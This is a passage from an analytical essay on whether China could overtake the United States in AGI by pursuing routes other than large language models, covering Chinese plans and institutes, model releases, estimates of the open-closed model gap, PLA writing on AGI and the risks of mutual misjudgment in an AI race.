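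Wu Zhaohui's call in March 2024 to explore general AI "in multiple ways" also mostly repeated long-standing policy. His examples were embodied intelligence, group intelligence, human-machine hybrids, enhanced intelligence and autonomous decision-making, and all but the first were in the 2017 plan. His call is therefore weak evidence that the government had lost faith in language models.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new Five-Year Plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI. In the English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026–2030*, the government promises to encourage AI agents, embodied intelligence and other technologies, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026) quotes the Chinese, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, and notes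 that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. The quoted Chinese has no word for "actively", and 路径 could mean one path or several. Because the clause doesn't define 通用人工智能, the term may mean only general-purpose AI.

The next sentence of the plan promotes general-purpose large language models. The same chapter calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a country needs for more scaling. A list of frontier projects includes a firmer commitment to another route, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The commitment comes at the end of an item on brain science that is mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and it has no budget.

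Both national plans also leave much of the choice of technology to companies and scientists. In 2017 the State Council wanted companies to choose the technical approach, and under the Five-Year Plan scientists and leading companies are to have more freedom to decide which technology to pursue. That is probably good for research, but it makes it harder for the state to move everyone to another route, and the leading companies have chosen language models.

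### Institutes and patient funding

China has set up lasting institutions for the other routes, more than its plans alone suggest. According to BIGAI's brochure, Zhu started special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities in 2021. In 2023 BIGAI and Peking University founded a national key laboratory for general AI, with Zhu as its director, and the education ministry backed a joint training programme. For embodied AI, Hannas and colleagues count innovation centres in eight Chinese cities or pairs of cities. Eight universities have announced plans for a degree in embodied AI.

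These programmes train people who will know something other than language models, which could matter a good deal if progress on language models stalls. But a student who entered Zhu's first class at 18 wouldn't finish a doctorate until about 2030. The embodied centres also work with large models. The Beijing centre is developing a robot brain that relies on them for planning, and both of China's national conferences on embodied AI had a panel on "embodied large models".

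Hannas and colleagues think that, other things being equal, China's directed approach may work better than a Western one that seeks quick profits. A directed approach needs long-term funding, tolerance of failure, and a larger share of grants for disruptive projects, and the Five-Year Plan promises all three. It also promises better ways to fund projects on which experts disagree.

But the government had promised nine years earlier to support research without consensus, and Chinese researchers still complain that they can't get that support. It is easier for a ministry to call for patience in a plan than for a grant committee to fund an idea that most of its members think is wrong. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that too few people were willing to take very risky bets. A summary of the summit by Longport, an investment platform, says that China most lacks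 "tolerance for uncertainty" and that its laboratories are under pressure to deliver predictable results.

### What Chinese companies are building

The largest Chinese AI projects of 2026 scale up language models. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and which Moonshot calls the world's largest open-weight model. Three days later Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion (Tunguz, 2026).

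K3 contains technical innovations, but they all improve the existing route. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* describes a network divided into 896 "experts", only 16 of which work on each request. Two new designs help information persist as it passes through the network's layers. Moonshot says that K3 gains about 2.5 times as much from extra computation and data as its predecessor did. Moonshot would have little reason to make scaling more efficient if it expected scaling to stall.

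Chinese executives sometimes describe their country's priorities differently. On the Davos panel that Geopolitechs reported, the speakers broadly agreed that China does not see AI as a race for AGI, computing power or ever-larger models. One of them was the president of Moonshot, which later built K3.

Private investors back the same route. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Moonshot told investors after K3's success that it planned to list there too. The evidence from company counts is more mixed. Beijing's Haidian district had more than 90 companies developing large models in 2024 and 297 working on embodied intelligence in 2025. But most of the robot start-ups need a large model.

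### The American "monoculture"

Hannas and colleagues fear that American companies would have nothing to fall back on if language models failed. They call this a "monoculture", a term from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every field contains the same plant. As evidence they quote François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, who said that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". They also say that commercial enthusiasm has made it harder for American universities to study alternatives.

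Since that study came out in January 2025, some of the critics it cites have started companies. Chollet co-founded Ndea, an American company that is trying to build AI that learns by writing small programs to explain what it observes. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, left to start AMI Labs in Paris. Investors have put large sums into several such companies.

| Company | Country | Approach | Sum announced | Date |
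|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | United States | Robot learning | $600 million | November 2025 |
| Unconventional AI | United States | Brain-inspired, low-energy computers | $475 million | December 2025 |
| Skild AI | United States | Robot learning | About $1.4 billion | January 2026 |
| World Labs | United States | World models in three dimensions | $1 billion | February 2026 |
| AMI Labs | France | World models | $1.03 billion | March 2026 |
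| Ineffable Intelligence | United Kingdom | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | April 2026 |

A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to someone's actions. LeCun's version predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel, and ignores details that nobody could forecast, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. Ineffable Intelligence is David Silver's company. Caixin's commentary on China's strategy mentioned Silver as part of the move away from scaling.

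These six companies raised about $5.6 billion in half a year. Beijing's 15-year fund for AI and robotics, one of the largest Chinese sources of long-term funding, averages less than $1 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because China has other funds and robot companies such as Physical Intelligence start from a large model. But Western investors are plainly funding the other routes too.

The big American laboratories are exploring other routes too. In August 2025 Google DeepMind released Genie 3, a world model that turns a written description into a scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in. That November, Google researchers proposed "nested learning", in which different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that new learning overwrites less of the old. The researchers were trying to solve catastrophic forgetting, one of Zheng Qinghua's main complaints about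 language models.

"Monoculture" is still a fair description of how American companies divide their money, most of which goes to language models. For the race, however, the amount matters more than the share. Lin Junyang of Alibaba estimated that the United States may have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. Take the lower figure, count China's total as 1, and suppose that China devotes 30% of its computing to other routes and the United States only 3%:

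China: 1 × 0.30 = 0.3
United States: 10 × 0.03 = 0.3

The two countries would be making an equal effort. If the American total were a hundred times China's, 0.3% of it would match China's 30%. The 30% is generous to China. Although it is the low end of Hannas's estimate, that estimate is for government spending on AGI, and companies that mostly build language models own much of China's computing power. The calculation would mislead if the new route came from an idea that could be tested on a few chips, because the number of people looking would then matter more.

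### What would carry over to a new route

If the route changed, the value of an American lead on language models would depend on the new route. Most of the chips would keep their value on a cognitive or embodied route, because the same graphics processors can simulate a room full of agents or train a robot. A route that needed neuromorphic chips would make these processors much less valuable. Even then, the owners of data centres would keep the buildings, the cooling and the grid connections, which can take years to obtain.

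If the route changed, engineers would have less use for some of their expertise, for instance in preparing text for training. They would still know how to run thousands of chips without failures, find errors in a huge program and tell a real improvement from a lucky result. They could learn a new method faster than newcomers could learn these skills.

Capital carries over to a new route if investors stay willing to provide it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term contest between open and closed models is mainly economic, because revenue attracts further investment. Chinese companies have many users but comparatively little income. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May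 and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The two figures cover different periods, but giving away a model's weights makes it harder to earn money from them.

A financial crash could reverse this advantage. If a stall frightened investors, American companies might run short of money just when they needed it for a new route, while a Chinese state institute could carry on. This is the strongest argument for China's patient funding, but it depends on a crash as well as a stall.

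Data that companies collect from customers would help only on some routes. Interconnects predicts that closed laboratories will pull ahead by training models directly on users' feedback. Records of how people correct an AI assistant would help train a cognitive agent, but would do little to help a robot learn to grip a glass.

AI systems that help with research may carry over to a new route better than any other advantage. A model that can write and debug code can do so for a spiking network as easily as for a transformer, so the leader in language models would also have better tools for finding their successor. These tools already save time on well-defined work, but they are much worse at inventing methods, as Epoch AI's test showed. For now, they would help a laboratory more with testing ideas than with coming up with them.

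China has access to similar tools. If its open models are only a few months behind American ones, its researchers can use assistants nearly as good as those the American public can buy. American laboratories would still be able to use their strongest models before releasing them, and they would have the chips to run many more copies. If AI begins to do most of the research itself, the number of copies could matter more than the number of scientists.

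### How quickly a breakthrough spreads

The best recent test of which country changes course first took place within the large-model route. In September 2024, as gains from pretraining slowed, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish the method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later, as Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) recounts.

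The change helped DeepSeek, which clearly gained a lot of ground by adopting the new technique quickly. In December 2024 it released V3, the model on which it built R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, puts V3 nearly ten months behind the closed models. R1 came out a month later, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it only 130 days behind. The two sources use different indices, so it is uncertain how much the gap shrank. American companies kept the lead, however, and one of them had found the technique.

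A Chinese discovery would spread at least as fast, because Chinese companies publish so much. Moonshot released K3's weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model on many chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). American researchers readily adopted GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek published. If a Chinese laboratory found a better route and described it just as openly, American laboratories could copy it within months and then scale it up with far more chips.

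A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Many observers suspect Moonshot of doing this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation from Anthropic's Claude is clearly part of K3's success, though nowhere near all of it. But a company can't start distilling until it has access to the stronger model, and copying that model's answers is a poor way to overtake it. K3 did much worse in mathematics and cybersecurity than its scores on popular tests suggested, which The Decoder considers a possible sign of distillation.

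A rival can download a cognitive architecture in minutes, but would need years to build factories for neuromorphic chips or cheap robots. China would therefore be most likely to keep a lead on a route that depended on manufacturing. A laboratory could also protect a discovery by keeping it secret, but it would then have to give up the openness that has won Chinese models so many users.

### The gap on the present route

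China is now close behind the United States on language models. Raschka measured the gap as the time since a closed model on public sale first matched an open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's latest model, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on 1 September. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, then scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open models by about three months.

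Other estimates use different evidence. Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into its own index. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, based its estimate on METR's time horizons. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* analyses 17 tests, separating those with published questions from those with private ones.

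| Estimate | Date | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz, for Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| 17 tests: published questions | After January 2025 | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 tests: private questions | After January 2025 | 8 to 10 months |

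The last two rows suggest that the usual tests overstate the ability of open models, whose developers may have trained them on published questions. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Particle.news' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S* reports that Tang Jie gave these unreleased models as a reason the gap might be widening.

OpenAI has since published some evidence for his worry. It measured how well its models predict unfamiliar text, which is a direct test of pretraining. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the results as showing little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model. So the slowdown that Li Guojie described in January 2025 was real, but it ended. Mowshowitz also thinks that K3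 is further behind in pretraining than in later training. One would expect a shortage of chips to hurt pretraining most.

However, these figures all compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and an unreleased Chinese model could be better than the best open one.

A lag of a few months is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best open model can handle tasks about 57% as long as those the best closed model can. If the length doubled only once a year, the figure would be 78%.

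Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month:

1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075
0.8 ÷ 0.075 ≈ 11 months

If recent trends continued, Chinese models would draw level with American ones around August 2027. This extrapolates from only a few models, and distillation may explain part of the faster Chinese growth. But it shows how a Chinese company might catch up without changing route.

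### Why a narrow gap makes changing lanes less attractive

A company that is far behind has little to lose by trying a different technology. Chinese carmakers were far behind in petrol cars, and electric cars gave them a chance to catch up. In language models, Chinese companies are already close to the leaders, with popular products, experienced teams and investors who expect them to continue the same work. Like the leader in the leapfrogging model, they have a good reason to stay with the old technology.

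In the worked example, if the follower's workers had made 9.5 units a day with the old technology instead of 6, each unit would have cost 7.37, compared with 8.75 using the new technology, so the follower would have kept the old technology.

The other conditions for leapfrogging are only partly present in AI. Chinese models are cheaper to use, which gives China something like the follower's low wages. But much of the leader's experience would still be useful on most of the new routes. Leapfrogging also requires the leader to overlook the new technology because it looks worse at first, but Western investors are already funding several routes that look worse at present.

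A stall in language model progress would help China less than the overtaking argument assumes. If American models stopped improving, Chinese ones would probably catch up within a year. Both countries would then have similar language models when they began looking for another route, but the United States would have more chips to use in the search.

The groups most willing to change route are those with no language-model business to protect. China has some, above all BIGAI, and state support may sustain them through years without a marketable result. The West also has such groups, including AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which each raised more than a billion dollars before they had a product to sell.

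## What Chinese military writers and strategists conclude about the race

Western studies of the Chinese military often quote Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who said that AI gave China a rare chance to overtake on the curve. Liu was then director of the science and technology commission under the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). His remark shows that the slogan had reached the top of the armed forces, but he was talking about how armies will fight, not about how to build AGI.

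### Liu Guozhi's remark

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) traces the remark to a CCTV News report of 22 October 2017. The report's headline calls military intelligentization, the transformation of forces and operations through AI, a strategic opportunity for "our military" to overtake on the curve (弯道超车). Four days earlier, Xi Jinping had told the Party's 19th Congress to speed up intelligentization. *Overtaking on the Curve?* (John Lee 2023) instead cites a defence ministry press conference of November 2020. Lee's citation is probably a mistake, since he gives the same reference for a different statement a few lines earlier.

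In Liu's version of the metaphor, the car behind is the PLA, the car in front is the American military, and the bend is a change in the form of war. Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping stages: mechanization, informatization (the use of networks, sensors and precision weapons) and intelligentization. The PLA came late to the second stage and struggled with it. If the third stage reduces the value of what the Americans learned in the second, the PLA has a chance to overtake them, much as a latecomer does in the economists' model of leapfrogging.

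The English translations can mislead. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) quotes an earlier statement that Liu made as a delegate to China's legislature. He said that China, facing disruptive technology, must seize the opportunity to 弯道超车, and that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania translates the racing phrase as "change paradigms", which a reader today could take as a call for a new paradigm of AI. Liu was describing a new paradigm of warfare, in which AI would change how units are organised, equipped and used. Kania also says in a footnote that "AI" in her study means narrow AI, built for particular tasks.

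Liu cannot have been betting against large language models, because Google's engineers had published the transformer only four months before the CCTV report. He also had a professional reason to call the opportunity rare, because his commission existed to promote new military technology.

Other military uses of the slogan are just as general. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, quotes Xi urging the armed forces to develop "strategic frontier technologies" and overtake those ahead by "turning sharply to surpass", her usual translation of 弯道超车. Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology describes AI as a cluster of technologies that will upgrade the whole military chain, according to China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*. Neither man favours one AI technology over the others.

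### AGI in the military newspaper

The most direct military discussion of AGI appeared on 21 January 2025 in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the armed forces. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) ask whether AGI would end war, become the ultimate deterrent, change the nature of war or overturn military theory. Both work at the PLA's National Defense University. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. According to Kania, he also researched AI as a visiting scholar at the University of California in the late 1980s.

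The writers almost certainly use "AGI" to mean human-level intelligence. An editor's note defines it that way, and after spelling out the Chinese term once, they use the English abbreviation.

Rong and Hu expect AGI to do more than improve existing weapons, because it would speed up scientific progress itself. Many people, they write, think large models can only make those weapons somewhat better, and compare this with cyberweapons, which turned out less powerful than many countries had hoped. Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would bring peace. Better intelligence would prevent some miscalculations, but it might also make commanders overconfident. If AGI favoured the attacker, the best defence would be to strike first, and both sides would have more reason to start a war.

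They are also unsure that AGI would deter anyone, because it is less frightening if commanders don't let it fire weapons by itself. Letting it do so, however, means handing decisions about human lives to a machine that commanders may be unable to control. The writers' first two priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

Rong and Hu remark in passing that "large language models are a representative form of AGI," which is their most important sentence for the overtaking argument. They treat large models as an early sign of AGI and name no other way to reach it. They do not compare China's chances with America's or use the racing metaphor. The fear of a surprise strike suggests they were thinking at least as much about China coming second as about China coming first.

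*PLA Daily*'s editors, who check contributions against official positions, approved the article, but it was a discussion piece on the newspaper's Military Forum page, not a policy. Its English translator found no visible follow-up. In 2025 and 2026, military writing turned to practical matters such as buying AI systems, deploying DeepSeek's models and connecting AI to command networks. On this account, the PLA was adopting large language models at a time when, according to the overtaking argument, it should have been looking beyond them.

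### What other military authors say about large models

A larger sample shows more disagreement about language models, but no campaign for an alternative. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's ground forces, read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with intelligentization. Forty discussed commanders' decisions, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 operations to influence people's minds, and 10 battlefield awareness.

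(He also writes that the 19th Congress of 2017 did not mention intelligentization. It did, as Kania and Bresnick both show, but this does not affect his count.)

Some Chinese military writers criticise ChatGPT in much the same terms as the civilian scientists. They add that much of the data in war is unlabelled and that the enemy falsifies some of it. They conclude that commanders should use such models carefully and keep people in charge.

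Other authors come close to endorsing scaling. They argue that with enough data, enough neurons and a sufficiently complex model, quantitative change may become qualitative change, and they offer ChatGPT as evidence. They warn against judging AI by its present faults, which they compare to Londoners worrying about the manure of 300,000 horses just before cars replaced horses. The military newspaper printed both sides of the argument about scaling, and the optimists expected their breakthrough from more of the same technology.

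This literature includes a few proposals for winning battles that look like other routes to AGI, though nobody in Takagi's account presents them as ways to build a machine with human-level intelligence. One idea is that a swarm of cheap, networked weapons could develop a collective intelligence that no single AI possesses, as a colony of bees does. Another is that AI could learn to fight future wars without studying past ones, just as the program AlphaZero taught itself Go by playing against itself. A third is that only quantum computers could learn fast enough to keep pace with a complex battle.

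The vocabulary can also mislead. "Cognitive domain operations" are propaganda and psychological warfare, unrelated to cognitive architectures like Zhu Songchun's. *PLA Daily* describes humanoid robots that assist soldiers and never need sleep, but it does not predict that they will become generally intelligent by moving about in the world.

In the military writing that these studies describe, no author ties victory to a cognitive, brain-inspired or embodied route to AGI. Such authors may still exist. Bresnick searched for articles that mentioned AI or machine learning together with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so he would have missed a military paper on brain-inspired computing that used none of those words. The articles he found also all date from 2020 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. Kania cautions that the PLA's real capabilities very likely extend well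 beyond what open sources reveal.

### Doubts about the PLA itself

When Chinese defence experts write for one another, they often sound less confident than Liu did. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and focused on the 59 that discuss obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers think AI gives China a chance to surpass the American military, but they also believe the United States is ahead in developing and using AI.

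Chinese military writers complain mostly about problems outside the algorithm. They say the PLA has trouble collecting and managing military data and building high-end sensors. Its communications might not survive a major war, its technical standards are weak, and it doesn't test new systems thoroughly enough for officers to trust them. A different kind of AI would solve few of these problems. For example, a spiking network would do no better than a transformer if it received false data over a jammed radio link.

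Lee describes the same mixture of hope and doubt. One Chinese assessment from 2018 found that the PLA's ships, aircraft and satellites were already collecting more information than its software could process. Xi has said that the PLA lacks the organisation and the people for the kind of war it plans to fight. The official timetable is correspondingly slow, with full modernisation due by 2035 and a "world-class" military by mid-century.

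A more recent RAND study points in the same direction. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. They conclude that the PLA wants AI mainly to strengthen its "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it. It hopes to do this by linking systems, combining information from land, sea, air and other domains, and moving data more reliably. They add that many PLA decision-makers have begun to recognise how hard this will be, and that tightly connected systems may give an enemy new weak points to attack.

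Military theory gives some reason to doubt that a force can skip a stage of development. Wang Huaimin (2024), in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*, a paper from the National University of Defense Technology, describes mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as a staircase. In this account, the mechanized age produced the computer, which overcame the limits of mechanization, and the information age produced AI, which will overcome the limits of informatization. If each stage grows out of the one before, a military that is weak in networks and data will find it hard to overtake a rival through AI.

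### Zhu Songchun and the struggle over narrative

Among civilians, Zhu has the most distinctive view of the race. In the January 2025 interview that Yuan wrote up, he said that competition over general AI is only partly about technology and is even more "a struggle for global confidence and for control of the narrative". Zhu sits on the national committee of China's main political advisory body, so he was addressing politicians and investors as well as other scientists.

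Zhu describes a self-fulfilling belief. American companies and commentators say that general AI needs enormous quantities of data, computing power and advanced chips, which other countries cannot match. Investors believe them and send their money to the United States, where it pays for more research and more chips. Companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest cautiously. The American lead then grows, which seems to confirm the original claim. Zhu calls the result a "confidence gap" and wants China to respond with its own theory of AI.

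Events soon gave him some support. Eight days after the interview appeared, DeepSeek released R1, and the following week Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a single day as investors changed their views about the need for computing power. But the shock did not last, and American companies went on to spend more on data centres than before. R1 was also a success on the existing route, so it did not advance Zhu's own.

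The shortage of chips is also real. Lin Junyang of Alibaba, who had no reason to flatter American companies, described it a year later as a daily constraint on research. Zhu's theory explains how pessimism could make China's position worse, but greater optimism would not end the shortage.

His maxim, "you fight your way, I fight mine", comes from Mao Zedong. In April 1947, during the civil war, Mao used the phrase to praise commanders in north China who planned to continue their own campaign even if the enemy tried to draw them away, so as to keep the initiative and attack the weaker enemy forces first. He used it again in September 1950, when China was considering whether to enter the Korean War. If the Americans fought with atomic bombs, he said, China would fight with hand grenades, look for their weak points and defeat them in the end.

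The maxim is therefore advice to a weaker side about where to fight. It does not assume that the weaker side's weapon is better. Mao did not rely on grenades for long, and China tested its own atomic bomb in 1964. Zhu's other favourite comparison, between his project and the "two bombs, one satellite" programme, fits poorly with the idea of overtaking by another route, because that programme caught up by building the same weapons as the leading powers.

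The maxim also has a long history in Chinese defence planning. Kania reports that since the 1990s the PLA has invested in "trump card" weapons aimed at weak points in American networks, the weapons that Jiang Zemin said "the enemy is most fearful of". She thought intelligentization might depart from this approach, because the PLA hoped to out-innovate the United States in AI, not only exploit its weaknesses.

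### What China would do if its leaders believed the argument

If China's leaders accepted all four premises, they would worry less about American chip controls, feel less need to match American spending, fund several routes to AGI, and doubt that the first AGI built on a large model would decide the race. Their behaviour fits the expectation about funding several routes fairly well, and the others only in part.

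Chinese statements about chips show considerable worry. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as part of a trade deal. The following month it reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying one of the chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. That order guaranteed customers for Chinese chips, which also run large models, so it doesn't necessarily show indifference to American ones.

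China's protests about chips are poor evidence of what its leaders think about AGI, because even a leader who was certain that language models would stall would want advanced chips. Lee recounts that the American government justified its controls of October 2022 by their effect on military planning, logistics, autonomous weapons, jamming and weapons design, and did not list AGI. Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research judged in December 2024 that China could not catch up in military AI in the short term, partly because of American restrictions on technology. The institute expected the PLA to compensate by concentrating on particular kinds of operation and finding new tactics for existing equipment.

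The spending figures are also ambiguous. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025 alone. The simpler explanation for the gap is that Alibaba has less money and cannot buy all the chips it wants, though a believer in overtaking might see admirable restraint. Moonshot and Alibaba still use the computing power they have to scale up language models, which is more revealing than how much they spend.

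National and city plans include other routes to artificial general intelligence alongside large models. This hedging is the behaviour that best fits a belief in overtaking, but planners could hedge without holding that belief. The PLA does not publish its AI spending by technique, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is hedging too.

Chinese strategists offer reasons to doubt that one breakthrough would be decisive, though these have little to do with changing route. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, regard AI as a set of tools that make existing military systems faster, more flexible and harder to destroy. They argue that it strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers while leaving the nuclear balance intact. But they were writing about narrow AI, and an AGI that could find submarines or disable command networks might upset that balance. Rong and Hu think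 AGI would be easy to use and would spread quickly, unlike nuclear weapons, so even small countries might soon have it.

The PLA's timetable may be the best evidence of whether China's leaders expect AGI to decide the contest within a few years. If they did, they would have little reason to plan for a world-class military by mid-century. However, the timetable dates from 2017, and governments often keep official targets long after their expectations have changed.

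### How Americans read China's intentions

American analysts draw very different conclusions from this evidence. Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown think China has a second path that Washington has overlooked, so they advise the US government to hedge and to watch Chinese research. Zhu openly discusses the path in interviews and his institute prints brochures about it, but most of the material is in Chinese.

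Others believe that Beijing is racing for AGI without saying so. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation wrote in October 2025 that AGI had "quietly become central" to Chinese strategy. The translator of the *PLA Daily* article cites Johnson in the introduction but objects that much of his evidence consists of official references to 通用人工智能, which may mean only general-purpose AI. A US congressional commission on China had already recommended, in November 2024, a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Such a programme would in practice be nearly the opposite of the Georgetown advice, because a government in a hurry would probably give most of the money to the route that looks closest to success.

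According to the translator, most experts think China is not racing to AGI. In June 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little evidence of a top-down AGI effort and argued that talk of a race served the interests of Western companies. In February 2026, Kyle Chan of RAND observed that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI and that Xi did not use the term at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. This view supports restraint, talks and cooperation on safety.

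It has two weak points. First, Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged he could not see into China's defence sector, and the *PLA Daily* article shows that at least two senior military scholars were thinking hard about human-level AGI. Second, the state is not the only actor. DeepSeek's founder has said "Our destination is AGI", and Zhipu describes its purpose in similar terms. A month after Chan's analysis, the new Five-Year Plan did mention general AI, though only in half a sentence.

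The measured performance of the models best fits the view that China is a fast follower. Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, mostly by adopting methods that others had proved. But people who agree on this still disagree about what to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important, because limited access to chips was what kept China from catching up. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and warned that too much regulation could hand the market to Chinese companies.

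| Reading of China | Policy it supports | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It has a second path | Fund other routes; monitor Chinese research | The United States wastes some research grants |
| It is secretly racing to AGI | A crash programme; more secrecy | The programme starts the race it was meant to win |
| It is not racing | Restraint, talks, joint work on safety | A Chinese advance takes Washington by surprise |
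| It is a fast follower | Protect models from theft and copying; tighter chip controls or more exports | Washington watches language models and misses a change of route |

### The risk of misjudging the other side

The worst-case reading has an advantage in this debate even if it is improbable. Suppose that preparing for a race that China is not running would cost the United States 1 unit, and that being caught unprepared by a real one would cost 9. If p is the probability that China is racing, preparing is the cheaper choice when:

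9p > 1 − p, so p > 0.1

An American official who thought it 85% likely that China was not racing would still prepare for a race, and a Chinese official with the same fears about the United States would too. Each would then see the other building data centres, hiring scientists and keeping secrets, and would think it more likely that the other was racing. The calculation goes wrong because it treats this probability as a fixed fact about the other country, when one's own preparations help to determine it.

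Something like this has already happened in military AI. In the mid-2010s, the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy turned to AI and robotics to preserve the American advantage over rivals, including China. Kania describes how PLA researchers studied the strategy closely and came to fear a technological surprise attack. In the spring of 2016, AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol prompted a series of high-level military seminars in China. American analysts then cited the PLA's new interest in AI, including Liu's statements, as a reason for the United States to compete harder.

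Bresnick found that the Chinese authors he read believe the United States is ahead in military AI, while some American experts warn that China has overtaken it. Both beliefs encourage haste. Kania worried in 2020 that the PLA might field unsafe or untested weapons in its hurry to gain an advantage. Rong and Hu similarly think that countries lagging behind in AGI are likely to deploy immature systems. They also say it is easy to overestimate an adversary because nobody has any practical experience with AGI.

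Researching several routes to AGI and better protecting the most capable models against theft are useful precautions under every reading, and they do little to alarm the other side. Bresnick recommends talks on limiting AI's role in nuclear command, on standards for testing military systems, and on confidence-building measures, though he doubts that binding agreements are achievable. The first official talks on AI between the two governments, in Geneva in May 2024, mainly revealed their disagreements. But that November, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could do so without agreeing on how AGI will be built or who will build it first.
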